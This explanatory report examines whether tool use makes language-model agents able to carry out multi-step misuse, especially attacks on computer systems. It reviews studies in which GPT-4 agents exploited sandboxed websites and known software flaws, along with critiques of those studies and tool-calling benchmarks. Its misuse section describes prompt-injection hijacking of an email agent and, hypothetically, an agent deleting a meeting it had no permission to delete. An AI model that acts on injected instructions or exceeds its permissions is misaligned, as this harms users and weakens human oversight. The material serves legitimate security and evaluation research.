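# Tool use and function calling as a capability threshold for misuse of AI agents

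## How a language model acts through tools

Tool use, also called function calling, is the ability of a large language model to produce requests that other software can execute, such as a web search, a database query or an operating system command. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Once a developer connects it to tools and feeds the results back to it, it can search a company's files, or fix a bug in a program and check that the fix works. The same setup could let it break into a computer. In 2024 the first studies of hacking agents linked successful hacking to tool use, and some researchers argued that tool use separated the models that could carry out attacks from those that could not. The argument matters because AI companies and governments base safety rules on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they treat a model as able to cause a specified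 kind of harm.

### One tool call from start to finish

A language model uses a tool by writing a tool call (or function call), which is structured output that names the tool and its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes what happens next. A program, not the model, executes the call, and the result goes back into the conversation.

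In *Calendar Agent with Native Multi Step Tool*, a worked example from the AI company Cohere, a user wants an hour-long appointment in the first free slot after 3pm, so the right time depends on what is already in the calendar. The developer has already written descriptions of two tools. One description contains the tool's name (list_calendar_events), a sentence explaining that it returns a day's events with their start and end times, and the single input it needs, a date in a fixed format. The other describes a tool that creates an event, given a date, a time and a length in hours. The model receives these descriptions as text, along with the user's message and a line stating today's date, which it needs because it has no clock.

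The model first outputs a short plan and a tool call, which consists of the listing tool's name and the date as its input. This output alone does nothing to the calendar. An ordinary program, here a few lines of Python, matches the name to a function, runs it and gets back three events, at 2pm, 3pm and 5pm, each an hour long. The program adds that list to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model then notes that the user is busy from 2 to 4 and from 5 to 6, and calls the second tool with a start time of 16:00 and a length of one hour. The program runs that too and reports success. The model's last output is a sentence telling the user about the appointment. It contains no tool call, so the program stops.

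The time "4pm" is not in the user's request. It came from the first tool's result, and a model that could only write text would have had to guess it. The calendar in Cohere's example is fake. The program returns the same three events every time, and the "create" function prints a line and reports success without saving anything. According to Anthropic's guide, a model receives only the tool's description and whatever the program returns, never the code in between, so it cannot see directly that the calendar is fake. Evaluators rely on this when they point an agent at a simulated target instead of a real one.

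Other companies' systems work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a developer guide that covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, describes an equivalent cycle that ends in either a final answer or more tool calls.

### From one call to an agent

Cohere's program kept running for as long as the model's output contained a tool call, so the number of calls, two in this case, did not have to be set in advance. That loop is most of what turns a language model into an agent, which is a model that can repeatedly call tools, receive the results and choose its next action. Anthropic's *Tutorial* on building an agent starts with a program that handles exactly one call, then wraps the call in a loop and adds a running list of the user's request, each tool call and each result. The program sends the whole list to the model every time. The list serves as the agent's memory, because the model otherwise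 retains nothing from one step to the next.

The loop also lets the model try to recover from failure. In a later version of the tutorial's program, a user asks for a meeting with 15 people, but the calendar rejects any event with more than ten. The program catches the error and returns its message to the model as the tool's result. In the printed run, the model tells the user about the limit and offers either to split the meeting in two or to invite ten people of the user's choice. It could also have retried with different inputs. Either response is a small example of adaptation to feedback, which means changing the next action because of what the target or tool returned.

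Everything in these examples apart from the model is the scaffold, or harness as some sources call it, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and loop. The scaffold determines what the agent can act on. A model with two calendar tools can only list and create events, however capable it is, while a model with a tool that runs operating-system commands can do roughly whatever that tool's user account is permitted to do. Scaffolds also set limits, such as a maximum number of rounds, and small design decisions affect how well the model performs. For example, OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn because accuracy is higher with fewer functions.

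Some of an agent's skill comes from the model's training rather than the scaffold. Anthropic publishes standard descriptions for a handful of tools, including ones for running commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with custom tools that do the same job. So it takes extra work to find out how much of an agent's success or failure is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

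### How models came to use tools

In *ReAct*, an influential early version of the loop, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a Google model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and receiving an observation. At step $t$, the agent chooses its next action $a_t$ based on its context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the full sequence of observations and actions so far. They widened the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$, the things the agent can do to its environment, to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is language. A thought is an action that only adds to the context and leaves the environment unchanged, for example a note that a search failed and that a different search term might work.

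In the main ReAct experiments, the researchers did not retrain the model but put one to six worked examples in the prompt. With access to Wikipedia, ReAct checked claims more accurately than reasoning without actions (60.9% against 56.3%), but did slightly worse on questions that required combining several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of failures on those questions that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. ReAct's characteristic failure was to repeat the same thought and action over and over. Its gains were larger in interactive settings, where it beat systems trained specifically for the task by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site.

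It is less clear why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested it on the household game and attributed the performance to close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, not to the interleaving of thought and action. Trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt the results. If this is right, the models of that period were mostly following a pattern in the prompt, which is a much weaker ability than working out what to do next.

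Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, put tool use into the model's training. They took GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and had it insert possible tool calls into a large collection of ordinary text. They ran every call and then kept only the useful ones, using a test that needed no human judgment. Let $L^+$ be the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has seen both the call and the result, and let $L^-$ be the error with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is smaller. The researchers kept a call only if

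$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$, that is, if seeing the result made the following text noticeably easier to predict. Then they trained the model on the text with the surviving calls left in.

The resulting model solved 40.4% of problems on one arithmetic test, against 14.8% with tool calls switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. When the team repeated the training on smaller models, those below about 775 million parameters benefited little from tools, except for an easy-to-use Wikipedia search. This is early evidence that the ability to use tools can appear once a model reaches a certain size, instead of growing evenly from the start.

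Toolformer was still not an agent. It made at most one call per question, and its training data had no examples in which one tool's output became another's input. It could not have handled even the two simple-looking steps in Cohere's appointment example. One of the team's tests used questions about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. The sensible approach is to get today's date from the calendar tool and then search for the answer as of that date, but the model used the calendar in only 0.2% of cases.

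Commercial products followed within months. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 13, 2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a request needed a function and to output a correctly formatted call. In a note titled *OpenAI*, posted the same day, the programmer Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. Developers no longer had to use examples to get a model to produce calls in a usable format.

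Developers still had to write a separate connector for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* addressed this in November 2024 with an open standard, which lets a developer make a service available once and connect it to any AI application that follows the protocol. By December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had all adopted it. That month, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* announced its transfer to a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Developers were then downloading its software kits about 97 million times a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a later figure of over 400 million. Downloads are a poor count of users, but the trend is clear, and a new agent can now start with many tools that other people have already built.

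Computer use lets a model operate software without a special-purpose connector. The model receives screenshots and outputs mouse movements and keystrokes, so any program with a screen becomes a tool. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* announced a public beta in October 2024. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, where people generally score 70–75% and the next-best comparable model scored 7.7%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, the company's copy of the official results. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task. These scores come from different versions of the test and are only roughly comparable,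 but they suggest that agents went from failing most such tasks to completing most of them in less than two years.

### Misuse, hijacking and unprompted action

An agent can do harm in three ways that discussions of "dangerous agents" often conflate. They differ in who intends the harm. Suppose an agent manages someone's calendar and email. It is misuse if the owner tells the agent to flood a former colleague with abusive invitations. It is hijacking if the owner asks for something innocent, but the agent follows instructions hidden in the description of a stranger's invitation and forwards the owner's messages. The agent can also do harm that nobody intends, for example if the owner asks for a free hour on Tuesday and the agent creates one by deleting a meeting it had no permission to delete.

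This kind of hijacking, usually called prompt injection, is possible because tool results enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and a model may treat a result as an instruction. OpenAI warned about this in its 2023 announcement, and advised developers to use data only from trusted tools and to have users confirm any action with real-world impact. Confirmation helps defend against a third party trying to hijack the agent, and may also catch an agent that has overstepped, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a user who wants the harm will approve the action. Anthropic treated prompt injection and deliberate misuse as separate problems when it released computer use. It also reported a harmless case of an agent straying from its task on its own, when Claude stopped work during the recording of a coding demonstration and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone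 National Park.

This report is about agentic misuse, in which a person uses an agent to carry out a harmful task that takes several steps. It deals mostly with attacks on computer systems, the best-studied form.

### Testing for the ability to attack

To test whether a model can attack a network, researchers use two main kinds of substitute, because attacking a real network would be irresponsible. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which participants prove they have succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag." Security professionals have long trained on these exercises, and they suit AI testing well because a program can check the answer. Most involve a single system or weakness. A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test attacks that need many linked steps, such as breaking into one machine and then finding a way to the next.

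Oversight of an agent also depends on where its model runs. When a company hosts the model, every turn of the loop passes through the company's servers, usually with the full history attached, so the company has a chance to notice what the agent is doing and stop it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so the developer has no such chance. Because the scaffold is ordinary code, anyone with suitable hardware can use everything an open-weight model can do with tools.

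Someone attacking a network can't write out all the steps beforehand, because each one depends on what the last one returned. If a model only produces text, it can describe an attack, but a person has to carry it out, read the responses and come back with questions. A model that is good at taking a step, reading the result and choosing the next step might not need that person. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that competent tool use is a threshold, the point at which a model becomes able to carry out a multi-step attack, but there are two reasons for doubt. Anthropic argued in 2024 that computer use mainly lowers the barrier to applying skills a model already has, and does little to increase them. If so, the threat depends on how much the model knows about hacking, and tools only let it apply that knowledge. Tool use also may not be a single ability. *ToLeaP* (2025), a review of 33 tests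 of tool use, notes that researchers commonly divide it into planning, choosing a tool, making the call and using the response, and a model could be good at some of these and bad at others.

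## The 2024 experiments that linked autonomous hacking to tool use

The idea that tool use marks a threshold for hacking draws heavily on two studies that a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published in February and April 2024. In both, GPT-4 broke into most of its targets while almost every other model failed completely, and the researchers attributed much of the difference to how well the models used tools. Those models are long out of date, but the researchers' claim about which ability makes an agent dangerous could hold for newer models too.

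### Fifteen sandboxed websites

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, February 2024) describes attacks on 15 websites that the researchers built, each with a known flaw. Every site had a working database and ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack could not hurt anyone. The flaws ranged from simple database injection, where a site passes a visitor's input to its database without checking it, to a combination of two flaws that lets an attacker log in as the administrator. The researchers rated four sites easy, six medium and five hard. For each site, they set a goal, such as stealing private user information, and gave the agent ten minutes to reach it without telling it what kind of flaw to look for.

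The scaffold needed as few as 85 lines of code. It gave the model a terminal, a Python interpreter, a browser it could control through code, and six public documents on web hacking. Its detailed instructions encouraged the model to be creative, see promising strategies through and try something else when one failed. The researchers ran ten models with this scaffold: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and eight open-weight models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which they picked because they placed high in a public chatbot ranking.

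Every model had five attempts at each site, or 75 in total. Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if at least one of the five attempts worked (a measure called pass@5), because an attacker only has to succeed once. By that count, GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%), GPT-3.5 exploited one (6.7%), and the eight open-weight models exploited none. But GPT-4 succeeded in only 42.7% of individual attempts, and it exploited three of its 11 flaws just once in five tries.

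The successful attacks were often long, averaging from 5 function calls for one of the easy flaws to 48 for one of the medium ones. A database attack, also rated medium, took 44.3 calls on average, or 38 without dead ends. The agent had to learn how the database was organised before it could extract anything, and had to retain that information for later steps. In several runs it tried one kind of attack, failed, and went back to try another.

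Fang and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found a flaw in one site, which held no personal information. This rate is much lower than 73.3%, although nobody knows how many of the 50 sites had a flaw to find.

### Why the open-weight models failed

The researchers described autonomous hacking as "uniquely enabled by frontier models that are highly capable of tool use" and of working with long contexts. They based this on the failed runs. Most of the open-weight models could not use the tools correctly, and many failed for that reason alone. Being fairly large or heavily trained on GPT-4 output was not enough, since the failures included the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and a 34-billion-parameter model trained on more than a million examples from GPT-4.

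OpenChat 3.5, with only 7 billion parameters, was the exception. It used the tools properly and attempted the right kind of attack in 19 of its 75 runs (25.3%), but it exploited nothing. On the simple database flaw, it tried the right attack in all five runs and failed each time, while GPT-4 succeeded in all five, averaging six calls. On a flaw in how a site handled uploaded files, OpenChat tried the right attack in four of five runs, and GPT-4 succeeded in only two. According to Fang and colleagues, OpenChat failed because it did not use what it found when it probed the website to carry out the correct attack, while GPT-4 changed its approach according to what the site returned.

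This result is more informative than the other zeros because it separates calling a tool from doing something useful with the result. It is also hard to check, because the researchers published no transcripts of OpenChat's runs, and readers cannot tell from a count of attempts at the right kind of attack why those attempts failed. A model that small may have known too little to write a working attack, whatever the website returned.

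The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. When they took away the six documents and the detailed instructions but left all the tools in place, GPT-4's pass@5 fell from 73.3% to 13%, or about two flaws out of 15. When they took away only one of the two, GPT-4 exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones, and losing the documents did more damage than losing the instructions. With all its tools but neither kind of help, GPT-4 did roughly as well as GPT-3.5 had done with everything, so skill with tools was evidently not sufficient, even if it was necessary.

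The open-weight models that Fang and colleagues tested scored zero, but the researchers expected such models to become capable of hacking with further tuning. In 2026, the security company Forescout named the open-weight Kimi K2.5 as one of the two most capable models it had tested at finding and exploiting flaws.

### Vulnerabilities in real software

The February study had an obvious weakness because the researchers had built the targets themselves. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws in real open-source software, including websites, Python packages and a program for managing containers (isolated environments for running software). A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet fixed. Fourteen of the 15 came from the CVE database, the standard public catalogue, which gives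 each flaw an official description. The other came from an academic paper, and thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers reproduced each flaw in a sandbox.

The researchers tested the same ten models with a 91-line scaffold based on the ReAct loop. The tools were similar to those in the first study, plus web search. Given the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 at least once in five attempts (86.7%) and succeeded in 40% of single attempts. GPT-3.5 and the eight open-weight models exploited none. The researchers suggested that this might be an emergent capability, one that appears suddenly in more advanced models, but said the question needed more investigation. The answer also depends partly on how one counts success.

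Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. It had the same tools and used them about as much, averaging 21.3 actions per run against 24.3 with the description, but it lacked a good idea of where to direct them. The agent typically tried variations of one kind of attack without going back to try another, and Fang and colleagues thought better planning would help.

This comparison is cleaner than the one between models because the model and its tools stayed the same and only the information changed. The February ablation had the same structure and a similar outcome. In both studies, the experiments that changed one thing at a time showed that information made a large difference, while the case for tool use came from comparing one model with another.

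The researchers also argued that these attacks were cheap. They divided the average cost of a run by the success rate, which gave 9.81 dollars per success on the websites and 8.80 dollars on the published vulnerabilities. They roughly estimated the cost of a human expert at 80 dollars for a website and 25 dollars for a published vulnerability, assuming for the website that the expert also needs five attempts. The cost per success also varies widely between flaws. If every website run cost the same, a flaw that GPT-4 exploited once in five tries would cost about 21 dollars per success, and no such figure can be calculated for the four flaws it never exploited.

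### Public exploits and the missing baselines

The security researcher Chris Rohlf criticised both studies within weeks. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), he objected that the February study had no baseline. Ordinary software had been automating many of these attacks for years, some of it by sending large numbers of requests until one worked, so without a comparison nobody could tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker anything new. He also thought finding one harmless flaw in about 50 live websites was a weak result.

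The April study compared GPT-4 with two widely used open-source vulnerability scanners, which found none of the 15 flaws. But the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, because they were of kinds the scanners do not handle. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a review of 19 papers on hacking with language models, warn that one of these scanners stops after a minute by default in its automatic mode, and that its results depend heavily on its settings. The scanners' failure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 was doing something conventional tools couldn't.

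Rohlf's second criticism, in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), was that GPT-4 was probably finding and reusing other people's work. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found public exploits, meaning ready-made code or instructions for attacking a flaw, for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. As a small test, he gave GPT-4 only the official description of one flaw. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploit supplied.

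The April results offer some support for this. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited most of the five, as it did when it had the description. The description, or the material it led to, probably also supplied part of the method. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* also reported that GPT-4 needed both the full description and further information from embedded links.

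However, copying probably does not explain all of GPT-4's successes. It exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two of the successes involved flaws for which he had found none. Nobody outside the group can establish what happened in the other cases because, as Rohlf also complained, the researchers released neither their code nor the records of what the agent searched for. He showed that the study had not ruled out copying, but not that copying took place.

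The Illinois group does not seem to have answered him directly. The closest thing to a reply is a later paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which tested a team of GPT-4 agents on 14 web vulnerabilities published after the model's training data ended. The researchers withheld the descriptions, so the agents had to find the flaws themselves. They write that they checked by hand that the agents did not look the vulnerabilities up. The team exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. So agents built on GPT-4 could exploit some real flaws without finding the answer online. This does not confirm the earlier 86.7% figure, because the scaffold was different and the researchers did not repeat the April experiment with web search turned off. They had also adapted the prompts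 to each vulnerability, for example by supplying a user account, and they kept those prompts private.

If Rohlf was right that GPT-4 mostly reused public exploits, the result would be less impressive as hacking, but the role of tool use would look larger. The other nine models ran in a scaffold with the same kinds of tools, including web search, and scored zero even though the answers were often a few lines long and easy to find. GPT-4's advantage would have been its ability to search, recognise what it needed and apply it to a live target, which is close to competent tool use. That ability could matter for misuse because many organisations take weeks to install a fix, but it would not make the agent better than a skilled attacker. Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois work, similarly conceded to a reporter that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do" (Adams, 2024,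 *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*).

### Whether tool use explains the gap

Neither study tested tool use by removing it. Fang and colleagues kept function calling in every condition of the February ablation, describing it as "not reasonable to remove" because the agent needs it to interact with a website. This was a fair point, since an agent that cannot reach a website will score zero however capable its model is. But intermediate conditions would have been informative. A person could have carried out the model's suggestions and typed back the results, or the researchers could have given every model a simpler way to issue commands. The evidence that tool use separated the models is that the successful one used tools well and most of the unsuccessful ones did not.

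GPT-4 also differed from the other models in ways that could have produced the same pattern. It was a stronger model in general and probably knew more about hacking. It ran on OpenAI's Assistants service, which handled function calls and managed the context, while the open-weight models ran through another company's service. The researchers also didn't test any model of similar ability. They had no access to Anthropic's Claude 3 or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. Because the other models tested were all much weaker than GPT-4, even a gradual improvement could look like a sudden jump.

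Some of the zeros may be due to limits on how much text a model can take in at once. In the April study, an average GPT-4 run took in 347,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and produced 1,700, because the tools returned whole web pages and long logs. With about 24 actions per run, that is roughly 14,000 tokens per action. Three of the eight open-weight models were Llama 2 models, which had a limit of around 4,000. A model with that limit could lose a website's response before it could adapt to it, which would look like poor use of feedback.

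Refusals may also have contributed to the zero scores in the two 2024 studies, which did not report how often each model refused. When Zhu and colleagues tried two newer and larger open-weight models in their team of agents, both scored zero, and Llama 3.1 refused to cooperate in 31% of cases. The models also often repeated the same failed approach, so refusals were probably not the only cause.

Work by other groups suggests that the gap was real but less absolute than the Illinois results imply. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, a paper they have since revised to include newer models, tested agents on 12 Linux machines. Each time, the agent started with an ordinary user's account and had to gain full control. It could only run a command or try a password, and it requested these actions in a line of plain text. Depending on the configuration, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 33–83%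 of the machines, GPT-3.5-Turbo on 16–50% and Llama 3 on 0–33%. A professional tester managed 75% without hints. These were different tasks and Llama 3 was a newer model than Llama 2, so the results do not contradict the earlier zeros, but they do show that weaker models sometimes succeeded when the interface was simple. By contrast, Happe and colleagues describe AutoAttacker, a separate team's system, in which GPT-4 completed all 14 tasks, GPT-3.5 three and two versions of Llama 2 none. Some of those tasks were as basic as writing a file, so Llama 2 seems to have been very poor at this kind of work.

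The samples were small, which matters more for some conclusions than for others. GPT-4 exploited eleven flaws and GPT-3.5 exploited one, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Fang and colleagues also claimed a "scaling law," a steady relationship between a model's scale and its performance, running from GPT-4 through GPT-3.5 to the open-weight models. The lower end of that relationship rests on the one flaw GPT-3.5 exploited, in two of its 75 attempts. Fifteen tasks and five runs per task were normal for the field, as both are the median in Happe and Cito's review. A larger sample would have reduced the uncertainty about each model's score but would not have shown why the scores differed.

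Secrecy is the more serious obstacle. The Illinois group did not publish its prompts for either study, the second time at OpenAI's request, but offered to share them with researchers who asked. There is a reasonable safety argument for withholding them, but readers can't tell how much the prompts helped, or whether they suited GPT-4 better than the other models. In an interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology said the 87% figure might be overstated and asked for the code and experimental details. The April study is at least partly reproducible, since it names the flaws and anyone can rebuild the software. For the February study, Happe and Cito found only coarse descriptions of the test sites.

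An older experiment comes close to the condition the Illinois group left out. In PentestGPT, a 2023 system that Happe and colleagues review, the model proposed each step, and a person carried it out and reported the result. GPT-4 broke into six of ten practice machines and GPT-3.5 into two. The sample was small, and the person could make limited corrections to the model's commands. Still, GPT-4 kept a clear lead when neither model had to operate the tools, so at least some of its advantage must have come from knowing what to try and interpreting the results.

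## Calling a tool, adapting to the result and holding a plan

The Illinois researchers attributed GPT-4's lead to its skill with tools, but that phrase covers several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. The simplest is issuing a valid call, which means choosing the right tool for the job and writing its name and inputs in a form that a program can execute. A nightly backup script does this perfectly. But if the disk fills up, the script issues the same command the next night and fails again, because it cannot adapt to feedback.

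A cheap robot vacuum cleaner adapts to results, since it turns when it bumps into a chair. But it keeps no map, so it may clean one corner five times and miss the bedroom. It can't hold a plan, which means keeping track of goals and facts over many steps. A satnav can hold a plan, because it keeps the destination through every wrong turn and stores the list of remaining stops. But it has no information about ice cream, so it will route a driver with a boot full of it through six hours of deliveries. Knowing the subject is a fourth ability, and it can also exist without the others. A language model without tools may explain double-entry bookkeeping in detail but have no way to enter a payment.

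The four abilities overlap in practice. An agent that looks up a shop's stock and gets back "minus 12" will adapt only if it knows stock can't be negative. Researchers can still test the abilities separately to some extent, and the models that do best on one don't always do best on another.

### How benchmarks score tool calls

The standard test of tool calling is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). In its simplest part, which measures little beyond the ability to call a tool, the model receives a request and descriptions of some functions, and has one turn to respond. A scoring program parses the response into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from each of its inputs, and compares the tree with a reference answer. The functions don't have to run, so the method works for thousands of them. In an example from *The Bitter Lesson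 of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and the area of a square whose sides are 5 long. The model passes if it calls the two right functions with 7 and 5 as inputs.

Later parts of BFCL are closer to an agent's work. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the current version, lists web search, memory and sensitivity to format among the things tested. BFCL also has a multi-turn part, which Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined in detail in *CAREFUL-Bench*. This part has 200 conversations, each in four versions, in which the model works with simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. After each user turn, a program runs a reference solution and checks whether the model left the services in the same state and obtained the same results along the way. Extra calls are not penalized,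 so a model can read the same inbox four times and still pass. A model that stops to ask permission before deleting a file fails the turn, because the simulated user follows a script and never answers.

Single-turn tool calling no longer separates leading models. Patel and colleagues ran 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 single-turn tasks. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, scored 81.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%, and GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the newest, scored 72.2%, with margins of error of four to five points. Newer models didn't consistently score higher on longer sequences either. On tasks that needed between two and 20 calls, GPT-4o scored 92.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 80.8%, although the margins were wider because there were only 52 tasks. The functions in these tests returned their own inputs, so no result gave a model a reason to change its approach.

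Models' scores differ more on the multi-turn part, and their ranking is surprising. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that Salesforce built for tool calling, averaged 70.1% in Kovalenko and Redchych's runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 49.1%. Part of the small model's lead came from the scoring rule. In one version of the 200 conversations, it made 48 destructive calls, such as deleting something or sending a message, that were not in the reference solution. Sonnet made 17. When Kovalenko and Redchych counted every conversation with such a call or a duplicated change as a failure, Sonnet led by 59.1% to 53.6%. They had a budget of $100 for commercial models and did not test Anthropic's larger Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so it is unclear how the best models would compare.

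Small differences in these scores mean little. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed the full records of one model's attempts at 200 BFCL tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. Some attempts had been marked as failures because of punctuation or details irrelevant to the request. Experts also judged six models' results on a new set of 70 tasks built by the same team. They passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 tasks and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 64. Only Llama 3.1 8B was far behind, with 41. A test of this kind can still identify a weak model, but it gives almost no indication of which strong model is the most capable.

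*ToLeaP* tested 41 models and met similar problems when it tried to reproduce the benchmarks it reviewed. It traced at least 10% of the failures it examined to errors in the benchmarks themselves. One benchmark cut off every response at 256 tokens, which left many answers incomplete. *ToLeaP* also examined the multi-turn BFCL conversations in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B had failed. In more than 70% of them, the model had missed a key clue, a fact it needed to identify and recall before acting. Having GPT-4o identify and recall the clues first reversed up to 60.9% of its failures. Many apparent tool-use failures on multi-turn tests are therefore failures to keep track of facts.

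### Recovering when a tool fails

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, set out to measure recovery directly. ("Misuse" in the title means using a tool incorrectly, not using it to cause harm.) They released 6,800 simulated tasks involving records, searches, files and schedules, and broke things on purpose. A tool might start expecting different inputs, a request might time out, a service might refuse permission, or an error message might be misleading. The agent has a limited number of steps, calls and retries. For $N$ tasks and a cap of $k$ tool calls, the budgeted score is

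$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{the agent completed task } i \text{ with at most } k \text{ calls}],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore cannot earn a good score by retrying forever.

Sigdel and Baral have so far published results only for three simple rule-based programs, so the benchmark does not yet rank language models. Each program completed 25% of the 1,000 test tasks. Adding rules that repaired faulty inputs raised the recovery rate from 0 to 25% but did not change overall success. None of the programs completed any task in which a service refused permission or limited the number of requests. Repeating or correcting a call does not help much when the agent needs a different approach.

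In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on language models. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools. A chosen tool fails at a chosen point in each task, and most tasks still have another route to the goal. Some failures are explicit, such as an error message. In implicit failures, the response looks normal but its content is wrong, as with the negative stock count.

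Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when every tool worked, the best result of the nine models tested, but averaged only 21.9% when there was a fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks without faults, about 70%, but more with them, averaging about 31%. Implicit faults reduced completion the most, and Sonnet 4.6 completed only about 6% of the tasks that had one. Across models, recovery from faults improved with model size 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task completion did.

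However, a prompt warning that tools might fail raised Sonnet 4.6's average from 21.9% to 42%. Part of the shortfall therefore came from a tendency to accept whatever a tool returned, rather than an inability to respond to failures. This matters for judging misuse because anyone who runs an agent can add such a warning.

### Two hundred failed attacks

The benchmarks above involve harmless tasks, and attacks might depend on the four abilities in different proportions. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with authorisation, to find its weaknesses. The researchers ran five published hacking agents, each with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The targets were 104 web exercises, 13 practice machines and a simulated company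 network with five machines. The researchers then sampled 40 failed runs from each agent, 200 in total, drawn proportionally from the three sets of targets.

Two researchers independently read the records and labelled the failures. They used open coding, which means they developed the categories from the records instead of starting with a fixed list, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent had reasoned correctly about what to do but could not execute it, for example because it wrote a malformed command. They called it a complexity barrier if the agent lost track of the task even though earlier successful calls showed that it had the necessary tools and knowledge.

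Capability gaps accounted for 42% of the failures. Missing tools and incorrect syntax made up 26%, and misread output and gaps in knowledge made up 16%. Complexity barriers accounted for the other 58%. In 18% of the failures, the agent forgot something it had found earlier, such as a password, and in 16% it committed too soon to one line of attack. In another 12%, it balanced exploring and acting poorly, typically by continuing to gather information without using it. In the last 12%, it completed individual stages but failed to connect them.

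The mix of failures changed with task length. On the web exercises, which typically take one to three steps, 68% of failures were capability gaps. On the company network, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures were complexity barriers.

These categories don't match the four abilities exactly. A missing tool is a defect in the scaffold, not the model, and the category that contains gaps in knowledge also contains misread output. Committing too soon is partly a failure to adapt. Classifying the failures also takes judgment, since an agent that pursues a hopeless approach may be searching badly or may not know that the approach is hopeless. Still, at most 26% of the failures came from an inability to issue the right call, including cases where the agent didn't have the tool.

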